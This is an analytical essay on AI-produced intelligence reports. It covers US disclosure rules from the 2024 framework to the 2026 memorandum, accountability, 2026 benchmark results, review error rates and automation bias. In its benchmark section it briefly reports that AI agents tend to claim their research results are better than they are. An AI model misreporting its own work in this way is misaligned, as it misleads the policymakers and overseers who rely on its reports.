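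A US strike on a school during the war with Iran raised similar questions about old information. Air Force Times reported that sources briefed on preliminary findings had told CNN that Central Command set the target's coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which did not show the school. It was still unclear whether a person had verified the target. AI targeting software had generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign, so the strike is poor evidence that people alone were at fault, but outdated data can mislead a human analyst as easily as a program.

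Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he also said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. If he is right, the military was short of people who could check targets years before its analysts had chatbots.

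The older failures show that people can produce false reports without AI, but the chatbot may still have contributed to this one. The false belief about Iraq's weapons lasted for years and many analysts shared it, so another review by the same analysts might not have helped. The error about the ship seems to have been much easier to find, since officials discovered it once they examined the underlying intelligence. The failure to check is more serious because the check was fairly simple.

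AI also made that check easier to skip. An analyst writing a report by hand had to work through the material and decide how to explain it, and might have noticed that the conclusion did not follow. A well-made report was therefore some evidence, though never proof, that its author had done this work. It is much weaker evidence when a chatbot can supply both the conclusion and the format in minutes.

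Poor checking therefore explains better than the chatbot why the report got so far, though the chatbot better explains why it existed. A ban on AI drafting would probably have prevented this report, but not the mistake about the *Yinhe*. Requiring someone other than the author to compare a report with its sources before release could have caught either mistake, depending on how good the sources were. That would also take time, and commanders in a war often have little. In the 2026 case, officials did make the comparison, but planes were already in the air by then.

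## The US rule on reports based solely on AI, 2024 to 2026

The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently didn't know that a chatbot had helped produce the report they were acting on. Since October 2024, a US rule had required agencies to warn readers about some reports produced with the help of AI. The Biden White House put the rule in a framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, its policy on AI in military and intelligence work. President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026, eight weeks after Ellis disclosed the CIA's AI-written report.

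### What the framework required

Memorandum 25 fulfilled a 2023 executive order that called for a policy on AI in national security, according to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The rule is in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which lists prohibited uses of AI. Agencies may not "produce and disseminate reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs" unless warnings make this clear to the reader.

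An agency could therefore release a report that no person had written or checked, as long as it told its readers. The same list bars AI from making the final decision on a person's asylum claim, even with a warning. The framework set the disclosure rule for AI-only reports about a year and a half before Ellis called the CIA's report a first.

The word "reports" covers raw intelligence as well as finished analysis, but the framework had extra rules for finished intelligence. It presumed a use of AI to be high-impact if AI was the "sole means of producing and disseminating" such intelligence. The high-impact category was for AI whose output could lead to serious harm to national security or people's rights. From late April 2025, an agency had to follow minimum practices before using AI in this way. These included weighing the expected benefits against the risks, testing the system in realistic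 conditions, training its operators and taking steps against automation bias. The agency also had to ensure "appropriate" human oversight, but the framework did not require a person to read each report before release.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time, for example if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer had to justify the waiver in writing and report it to the president's national security adviser within three days. Waivers did not extend to the list of prohibited uses, so an agency that waived testing still had to warn readers when a report was based solely on AI.

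### Whom the rule bound

The framework names several department heads, including the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, and also covers the heads of other agencies that use AI in a national security system, the legal term for the computer systems behind intelligence and military work. It does not name the CIA director, but in January 2025 Directive 505, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), removed any doubt that the framework's restrictions apply to the CIA. The directive covers every US intelligence agency and made those restrictions part of their common rules on AI risk.

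Agencies did not have to apply the framework when they ran AI in controlled tests or tried out a product they were considering buying. They also did not have to put a warning on a report they never released, because the prohibition covered only reports that an agency both produced and disseminated. If the CIA's AI-written report was an internal trial, the agency could have left it unlabelled.

The agencies were responsible for enforcement. Each had to appoint officials to oversee its use of AI, and a footnote rules out any right that an outsider could enforce in court. The list also prohibits using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the things it describes, so a label missing because of a software fault might not have counted as a breach.

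### What counts as "solely"

The framework doesn't define "solely", the word that determines which reports need a warning. Suppose a language model drafts the truck assessment and a manager corrects two paragraphs. On a lenient reading, any human contribution exempts the report, so a manager who approved forty drafts in a morning would exempt them all. A stricter reading would require a warning unless someone had compared the draft with its sources. The stricter reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a manager can correct a draft's grammar without checking its claims.

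The phrase "based on" also causes difficulty. If a model condenses a case officer's notes into a raw report, the CIA could argue that the report is based on what the agent said and that the AI only worded it. An analyst could also write every word of a report whose only evidence is a truck count by NGA's software. Taken literally, the rule would require a warning on the analyst's report and perhaps none on the model's. The provision on finished intelligence avoids this problem because it refers to how an agency produces the analysis, whatever the evidence.

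The framework was probably still in force at the time of the false report about the Chinese ship, and the military had to follow it. Under the strict reading, the report needed a warning because nobody had independently confirmed the chatbot's nuclear claim, but under the lenient reading, the analyst's small part in the work was enough to exempt it.

### Whether the rule applied in April 2026

The framework was almost certainly in force when Ellis spoke on 9 April 2026. ODNI had signed Directive 505 three days before Trump took office, and later amended it to fit three of his executive orders but left the references to Memorandum 25 and the framework in place. On 8 April, AGORA, a database of AI rules with links to Georgetown University, still listed the framework as enacted (*National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024). The White House would have had little reason to rescind Memorandum 25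 in June if it had already lapsed.

The CIA therefore had to warn readers if it released a report based solely on AI. If the report was finished intelligence and AI was the sole means of producing and releasing it, the CIA also had to follow the minimum practices or obtain waivers. It is unclear from Ellis's remark which of these requirements, if any, the CIA met.

### What Trump's memorandum changed

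The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" very likely includes it, because the framework's text describes it as fulfilling a section of Memorandum 25 and ODNI called it a companion document. In July 2026 the intelligence agencies' public AI page, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still listed the framework, probably because nobody had updated the page.

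Memorandum 11 does not require anyone to tell readers that AI wrote a report. It does require AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. A warning to readers would help with monitoring and correction, because a policymaker who knows that AI wrote an assessment is more likely to report a strange sentence as a possible fault.

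Trump gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a more detailed policy on governing AI in national security systems. The policy was to stay as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies. A classified annex was due by the same date, and a training curriculum and standard methods for testing AI were due a month later. After that, agencies had to bring their own policies into line and review them every year.

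Neither the committee nor the budget office seems to have published the policy by early December. It may be late, or the government may have withheld it from the public. The policy or the annex could include a duty to warn readers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, also from June 2026, sets out how the committee works, but its stated purpose is cybersecurity.

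### The duty to warn in Directive 505

Directive 505 separately requires intelligence agencies to inform recipients, "such as through a watermark", when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. This duty is in one respect broader than the framework's. A manager's corrections would not remove the duty, because a model that drafted the truck assessment has substantially influenced it even if a person rewrote half.

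| | 2024 framework | Directive 505 |
|---|---|---|
| When readers must know | the report is based solely on AI outputs | AI produced or substantially influenced the data |
| Exceptions | none for the warning | operational needs, security, protection of sources and methods |
| Who must comply | military, intelligence and other agencies with national security systems | intelligence agencies |
| Status after 5 June 2026 | almost certainly rescinded | probably in force |

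The exceptions could matter a lot at the CIA, where protecting sources and methods affects almost every report. For example, a label might reveal that software can read a certain kind of intercepted message. A label that says only "AI drafted this text" seems less likely to endanger the agent in the procurement office. Most of the directive, including this duty, doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

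It is uncertain whether Directive 505 remained in force after Memorandum 25 ended. ODNI wrote the directive partly to carry out the memorandum, so it could count as associated guidance and have ended with it. But ODNI also based the directive on older authorities, including a law that requires the director of national intelligence to set policies on AI. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, these policies must cover matters such as testing and documentation. A presidential memorandum can't repeal a law, although the director could drop the watermark rule and keep a policy on testing.

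Memorandum 11 also tells agencies to update their existing policies after the new guidance arrives, which suggests that those policies continue until then. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* listed the directive in April 2026. An archived ODNI list still included it in July, which is weaker evidence. The duty to warn probably still applies inside the intelligence agencies, except under the parts of the directive that depended on the framework.

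The rule probably no longer applies throughout the military. US Special Operations Command Pacific is not one of the 18 intelligence agencies, so Directive 505 would not cover the analyst who reported on the Chinese ship, unless the analyst was on loan from one of those agencies. With the framework gone, no published rule clearly requires a warning on another report like that one.

### The case for the change and its critics

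The White House mainly argued that agencies needed to adopt AI faster. Memorandum 11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and for dangerous dependence on single suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that Memorandum 25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view in the White House that the agencies needed to speed up, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the change a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

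Parts of the framework fit this description. An agency that wanted AI to produce finished intelligence on its own had to complete an impact assessment, an evaluation and regular reviews, and its chief AI officer had to promote "equity and inclusion" in the bodies that governed AI. The complaint about single suppliers fits less well, since nothing in the framework ties an agency to one. Memorandum 25 was not hostile to adoption either, since in it the White House (2024) warned that losing the country's technological edge would greatly harm national security.

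None of these arguments is a reason to drop the warning. NGA's software already adds its machine-generated label automatically, so a warning need not take up any of an analyst's time. It might slow readers down, but it is meant to make them look harder at the report.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected to the new memorandum four days after Trump signed it. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties but gives agencies little idea of how to protect them. The old framework had prohibited certain uses and required minimum safeguards for others, and EPIC found nothing comparable in its replacement. EPIC also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when noncitizens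 in the country have such rights too. EPIC did not discuss reports written by AI, but its general complaint applies to them, because Memorandum 11 gives agencies only general aims in place of the specific instruction they had in 2024.

Two former officials were less critical of the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change and welcomed the emphasis on human accountability, but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry it out. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum combined speed with safeguards by making reliability a condition of contracts. He wanted Congress to write its main elements into law.

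Horowitz is probably right that the broad policy continued, since both presidents wanted agencies to use more AI and to hold people accountable for it. But the rule on reports written by AI did change, and the continuity he describes depends on what accountability means when no person has written the report.

### Who answers for a report no analyst wrote

Suppose that software writes and releases an assessment that troops will probably move north, and a government acts on it. It then turns out that the software ignored an auction notice for the army's old trucks. An analyst might have asked the original question, engineers built the system, a manager was responsible for the subject, and a senior official allowed the software to publish without review.

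In a September 2026 article on intelligence as a delegation, Martin writes that intelligence officers have two responsibilities, collecting information and making sense of it. An officer who hands the second task to a model delegates it again, so the policymaker relies on the CIA, which relies on the model. Without a warning, the policymaker doesn't know about the model's role.

When a person writes the analysis, a manager can ask why the auction notice is missing, and an analyst who keeps leaving out contrary evidence may lose the job. A model can also give a reason, but the reason may not describe how it arrived at the text, and the agency can't discipline it. The people who delegated the work therefore have to remain responsible for it. Directive 505 takes this position, making intelligence personnel "responsible and accountable" for analysis and outcomes derived from AI.

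The directive does not specify which personnel. It also requires that staff be able to challenge and reject what AI produces, which works when an analyst reads the draft. If the software releases an assessment by itself, nobody has had that chance with that report, and blaming the analyst who asked the question would be unfair. Responsibility would more reasonably fall on the official who decided that the system was good enough to publish unchecked, because that official accepted in advance that some assessments would be wrong. An agency could name the official on the label so that readers know whom to contact.

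Memorandum 11 places accountability higher up, with "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies". But the obligations it gives them there concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. A CIA director could meet all these obligations and still release a badly wrong assessment of the trucks. Agency heads already answer for their agencies' errors, but they can't read every report, so their accountability works only if someone below them is responsible for checking.

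### Citing sources and stating confidence

Directives 203 and 206, ODNI's standards for analysis and sourcing, still apply to finished intelligence, including any AI writes. Both are older than Memorandum 25, so its rescission should not affect them. Directive 505 requires agencies to design and deploy AI so that their staff can meet both standards.

*AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, a commentary on the national security website The Cipher Brief, lists four unsettled questions about applying standards designed for human analysts to AI and credits them to Ellis. They are how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis, how much confidence to place in it, how to tell an AI's synthesis from a person's judgment, and which standards should govern AI-generated content in finished intelligence. According to the commentary, Ellis said CIA analysts were already experimenting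 with ways to evaluate, validate and cite such content. The commentary argues that leaders should redesign the standards without abandoning them.

Citation is the easier problem when the model works from documents. The endnotes can point to the agent's report and the satellite images, as they would in an analyst's draft, and a reviewer can check that each one supports its sentence. The model itself is a poor thing to cite, because the same question may produce a different answer the next day. It belongs in a note on method, such as this one:

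> A language model drafted this assessment from the four reports cited below. An analyst compared each citation with the original but did not search for other reports.

The second sentence is worth more to a reader than a bare "AI-generated" label, since it discloses that nobody looked for the auction notice.

Citation becomes harder when the AI's output is itself the evidence. A program might search more records than anyone could read and find that a pattern in an army's truck orders over twenty years precedes troop movements. No single document contains that finding. The analyst would have to cite and keep both the data and the program so that someone else could repeat the search. Under Directive 505, agencies should keep inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable", which allows for systems where tracing them isn't practicable.

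Confidence is the least settled of the four questions. A model can write "moderate confidence" or "likely" without any basis for either. Running the model again doesn't solve this, because even if 18 of 20 drafts predict that the troops will move, all 18 may rest on the same mistake about the same purchase order. An analyst who has examined the evidence can set the confidence level, and then a human has written at least that sentence of the report. Without an analyst, the agency would need a record of how often the system's earlier judgments of the same kind proved right.

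The Cipher Brief commentary also describes a hypothetical ambassador who questions an AI system directly and gets a "validated assessment" within the half hour before a meeting. The ambassador would know that a machine had answered, so a warning like the 2024 one would add little. But the ambassador couldn't tell whether anyone had checked the answer. The commentary does not explain who would validate it in that half hour, and it notes elsewhere that validating sources and approving a product can take hours or days.

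## Tests of AI systems on research and analytic writing

The CIA has not released its AI-written report, so nobody outside the agency can judge how good it was. The next best evidence comes from several public tests in 2026, in which researchers gave AI systems a research or writing task to do alone and people graded the results. None used secret material, and in most a person chose the question.

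### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that measures the progress of AI, tests models on tasks that its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Human graders gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of about 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two models are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of general ability, which combines many standard tests. A model's place on such an index therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well it does office work.

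The November test followed a first round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) described its design in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. This is close to the arrangement in which an analyst asks about the trucks and the software does everything else up to the review.

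The score is the share of items on a grading list that the work satisfied. The October leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for changes if a person had submitted it. It also cautions that a model may earn its points on the easier items. Suppose a CIA manager graded the truck assessment on 50 items and the draft satisfied 41, or 82 percent. The draft would get the same score whether all nine failures were untidy map labels or one was the claim that the army is about to move, when the evidence fits the replacement of an old fleet equally well.

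In one of the October errors, GPT-6 Astra drew an unsupported conclusion without inventing any facts. It set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment on other language models, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. An intelligence system could make the same mistake by searching half of a satellite archive, finding few trucks and concluding that the army has few. A reviewer who compared each sentence with its source would miss the error unless they also checked what the software had searched.

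In the November round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These are serious faults under US tradecraft standards, which require analysts to assess plausible alternatives and put the main message first. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to make a model the only reviewer of its own draft. They did better at analysing a data centre, which is probably the closest of Epoch's tasks to an intelligence analyst's work. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on that task.

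Epoch used few tasks, and it both set the standard and graded the work. Full marks represent the quality the group wants from an employee, though an employee's first draft might not earn them either. The results also become outdated quickly. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and the group had partly automated that step in its daily work.

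### Inventing methods and finishing paid projects

A system that works without people from question to release has to decide for itself which lines of inquiry are worth pursuing. A test named InnovationEval examines a similar ability in machine learning. AI agents try to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers recently published and that the models have never seen. In the first version, the human technique was a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts produced 15 percent of its gains, despite using computing time worth thousands of dollars, according to Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

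One technique is a small sample. A published success is also a demanding standard for comparison, because researchers who tried something that year and failed are less likely to have written a paper about it. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If agents exaggerate their own results, doing so would be dangerous in a report that includes confidence levels.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional and count the project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. When the index was released, the best agent automated 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported rates of 15.8 percent for Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8,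 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5.

That is a sixfold increase, though part of it may come from better software for letting the models use tools and work through many steps. Anthropic has since released newer models than Fable 5. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and web apps as well as data analysis, so an agent that fails most of them could still write a good memo.

### Tests closer to intelligence work

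*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) is a benchmark modeled on the work of analysts who study cyberattacks using open sources such as threat reports, disclosures of software flaws and social networks. In its three stages, triage, deep search and drafting, the analyst decides which incoming items deserve attention, gathers more information about them and writes a report. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested single tasks, such as naming who was responsible for an incident from an account of it. The three stages correspond to two of the five steps in making an intelligence report, choosing the inputs and drafting.

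*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review published in July, gives the results of an evaluation with the same three stages, very probably the same evaluation. Models could produce structured drafts during triage and search, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on the hardest subjects, which were the attackers' technical infrastructure and complex cases of attribution (working out who was behind an attack). Attribution resembles the question about the trucks because both require a judgment, from incomplete evidence, about people who are hiding something. The models tested were older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so newer ones might do better.

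The review also criticises researchers for blurring the difference between drafting a report and producing verified intelligence. A verified report must show where sources disagree, state confidence levels that match how often such judgments prove right, and let readers trace every claim to a source. An analyst must also check it for errors and for material that an adversary has planted. No paper in the review demonstrated a language model system that fully met this standard.

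By that definition, a report that no person had checked would fail however good it was, so the finding is weaker evidence about the quality of AI's writing than it first seems. It is better evidence of a gap in the research, which had not shown that AI could meet even the parts of the standard that don't require an analyst.

*GeopoliticalQA* (2026) tests a narrower skill, answering questions about geopolitical and strategic reports. Its dataset contains 415 reports from various organisations and 5,525 pairs of questions and answers. The paper focuses on systems that search an archive and give the relevant passages to a language model, so the test suits Osiris better than it suits a system that writes assessments.

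Each answer comes from a report, so the test measures whether a model represents the report correctly, even if the report is wrong. A model asked what US agencies believed about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion would score a point for accurately stating their mistaken belief.

### A report with forty claims

An error rate that sounds low for a single claim can be high for a whole report. As an invented example, suppose an AI system writes a truck assessment containing 40 factual claims, such as "400 trucks" or "delivery by September". If each claim is 98 percent likely to be right, and a mistake in one makes mistakes in the others no more or less likely, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98 to the 40th power, or about 45 percent. More than half of such reports would contain at least one error.

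If a reviewer then catches 80 percent of the errors and corrects them without adding new ones, the chance that a given claim is wrong falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. The chance that all 40 claims are right is then 0.996 to the 40th power, or about 85 percent. For that chance to reach 95 percent without a reviewer, the system could make only about one error in every 780 claims.

Forecasts need a different test, because an analyst who says an event is 70 percent likely has not necessarily made a bad forecast if the event doesn't happen.

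In practice, errors are not independent, because several claims often depend on the same document. Suppose ten of the 40 claims rely on the purchase order, and there is a 2 percent chance that the model misreads it and gets all ten wrong. The report now has 31 separate chances to go wrong instead of 40, so the probability that it contains no error rises to about 53 percent. The average number of errors per report stays at 0.8, but the worst reports contain many more errors than before. When the model misreads the order, the ten wrong claims also agree with one another, which makes the report look well supported.

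The errors a reviewer misses can also be mostly of one kind. Suppose four out of five errors are wrong numbers or citations, and the reviewer catches all of them by opening the sources. The rest are overstated conclusions, which the reviewer always misses. The reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, but every error that reaches the policymaker is an overstated conclusion, which is the more serious kind.

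### Whether reviewers keep checking

An agency can't assume that a reviewer will keep catching 80 percent. In a 2022 working paper on a field experiment with recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard found that people with a high-quality AI tool became careless over time and let it take over, which he called "falling asleep at the wheel". This measured case of automation bias suggests that a better tool can make people check less.

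A better model could then lead to worse reports. In the example, suppose a new model halves the error rate to 1 percent, but the reviewer comes to trust it and catches only 40 percent of the errors. The share of claims that remain wrong rises from 0.4 percent to 0.6 percent, and the chance of a report without errors drops from 85 percent to about 79 percent. Managers who looked only at the model's accuracy would think their reports had improved.

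Surveys and laboratory studies also suggest that trust in AI makes people careless, but they don't prove it. Fast Company Middle East describes Microsoft research that associated higher confidence in generative AI with less critical thinking. People who think less critically may trust AI more to begin with. In 2023 Scientific American reported that people absorbed an AI system's biases and kept them after they stopped using it. If intelligence officers react the same way, an analyst who works for a year with a model that classifies every military purchase as a threat may continue to see such purchases as threats after they stop using it.

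Recruiters and intelligence reviewers work under different conditions. The British officials in the January 2024 exercise were wary of AI output while researchers watched, but the analyst in the Chinese ship case accepted a chatbot's wrong answer. An agency could test its own reviewers by putting known errors into practice drafts and counting how many they find. It would have to repeat the test after some months, because the recruiters became more careless over time.

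### Questions without settled facts

In March 2024 a former defence intelligence officer argued in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* that generative AI works best with plenty of reliable sources, whereas the sources on an issue worth an intelligence analyst's time are incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory. More accurate models would not necessarily overcome this objection. He quoted Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." Only the simplest questions, such as whether an object is at a certain place, have a yes or no answer. More important ones concern what a leader intends.

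He gave two further reasons. The first was that adversaries conceal and falsify information, so more data can mean more deception. The second was that intelligence failures come from exceptions, while a language model learns what usually happens. A model trained on accounts of a hundred armies buying trucks to replace old ones may be slow to recognise the one buying them for an invasion. He accepted AI for routine updates and summaries, provided that people checked them.

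Later results weaken part of this argument, which dates from when models often invented facts and citations. By November 2026 that was less of a concern with the best models. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) found Fable 5.2 close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer, and said its remaining weaknesses were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, not a count of errors, but Epoch's graders also described faults of judgment more than fabrications.

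The central objection largely holds despite those faults. Hong and colleagues found that AI did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones that required judgment. They also noted that benchmarks are often limited to work that is easy to grade. Intelligence questions about intentions are open-ended and hard to grade, so good results on other tasks are weak evidence of how well AI would answer them.

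But the lack of settled facts makes a human analyst's work hard to check too. This is a reason for caution about any assessment and doesn't show that people write better ones. Many questions also get an answer eventually, such as whether the troops move north by October.

An agency could collect forecasts from analysts and AI systems and score them once the outcomes are known. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an AI system puts the chance of a troop movement at 70 percent and an analyst puts it at 90 percent, the AI system scores 0.09 and the analyst 0.01 if the movement happens. If it doesn't, the AI system scores 0.49 and the analyst 0.81.

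| Outcome | AI's score (70 percent) | Analyst's score (90 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| the troops move | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| the troops stay | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The analyst does better if the troops move and worse if they don't. The better forecaster can be identified from an average over several hundred forecasts, rather than from a single event.

The questions have to be new, because a model's training data may include the outcome of an old crisis. InnovationEval similarly used a paper that the models had never seen. Deception is a harder problem, because if the ministry ordered the trucks to fool foreign agencies, years might pass before anyone discovered it, and some intentions never become known.

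### Pfaff's argument about analysts' thinking

Debora Pfaff, who teaches research at the US National Intelligence University, wrote about AI's effect on analysts in the CIA's journal in June 2026. She argued that earlier technology mainly changed the inputs to analysis, by supplying more data or processing it faster, while people still did the reasoning. Generative AI suggests hypotheses and explanations, which in her view makes it a co-author of the analysis even when an analyst writes the final text.

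An AI model can influence an analysis before anyone has a draft to review. If an analyst asks a model how to approach a truck purchase and it offers three explanations, the analyst may spend a week weighing those three and never think of a fourth. Using the model at later stages can influence those decisions too. Comparing the finished draft with its sources would not reveal this, because the draft would not mention the missing explanation.

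Pfaff also expected AI to affect institutions. Junior analysts learn by discussing problems with experienced colleagues, and they may do less of that if they can ask a model. If many analysts use the same model, they may converge on the most common interpretation, although the standards call for alternatives. She recommended that agencies record which parts of an analysis came from AI and which prompts produced them. She also wanted them to use several models, teach analysts about AI's weaknesses, require devil's advocacy and investigate wrong assessments to which AI contributed.

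Her article relies more on reasoning than on measurement, and some of the reasoning is weak. To support the claim that AI cannot think, she noted that a language model, if asked, will generate text saying it cannot create new knowledge. A model's description of itself mostly reflects its training, so this is poor evidence either way. Her main argument doesn't depend on whether AI can think, because an AI system's suggestion can steer an analyst in either case.

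Research outside intelligence work gives her argument limited support. According to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, a study of essay writing indicated that chatbots help people who have already learned a subject, while people who use them instead of thinking may learn nothing. The researcher Nataliya Kosmyna stressed that the findings were preliminary. They concerned brain activity during one task and did not show lasting damage.

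If the pattern holds for intelligence work, new analysts would be more likely than experienced ones to suffer the harm that Pfaff describes.

### The comparison with human analysts

Defenders of AI can point out that human analysts also make mistakes and are slower. Many analysts shared the false belief about Iraq's weapons, and people wrote the 19 products that the CIA retracted or revised in 2026. A formal assessment by several agencies can take months. For an official who has to decide about the northern border tomorrow, a fairly good assessment today is more useful than an excellent one next month.

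The reply shows that AI shouldn't be held to a standard of perfection, but not that it meets the appropriate standard. A fair comparison would give analysts and AI systems the same question and documents, and graders wouldn't know who had written each report. They would count serious and trivial errors separately and take into account the time spent on review. The Remote Labor Index compares AI with paid professionals, but on other kinds of work. Epoch compares AI with a standard for employees.

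Faster drafting could also weaken review over time, an effect that a single comparison would not show. Reviewers learn to spot weak inferences partly by writing assessments and having colleagues critique them. If software does most of the drafting, an agency can save time for years while experienced analysts remain to check the results. Their successors would have had less of that practice and might catch fewer errors.
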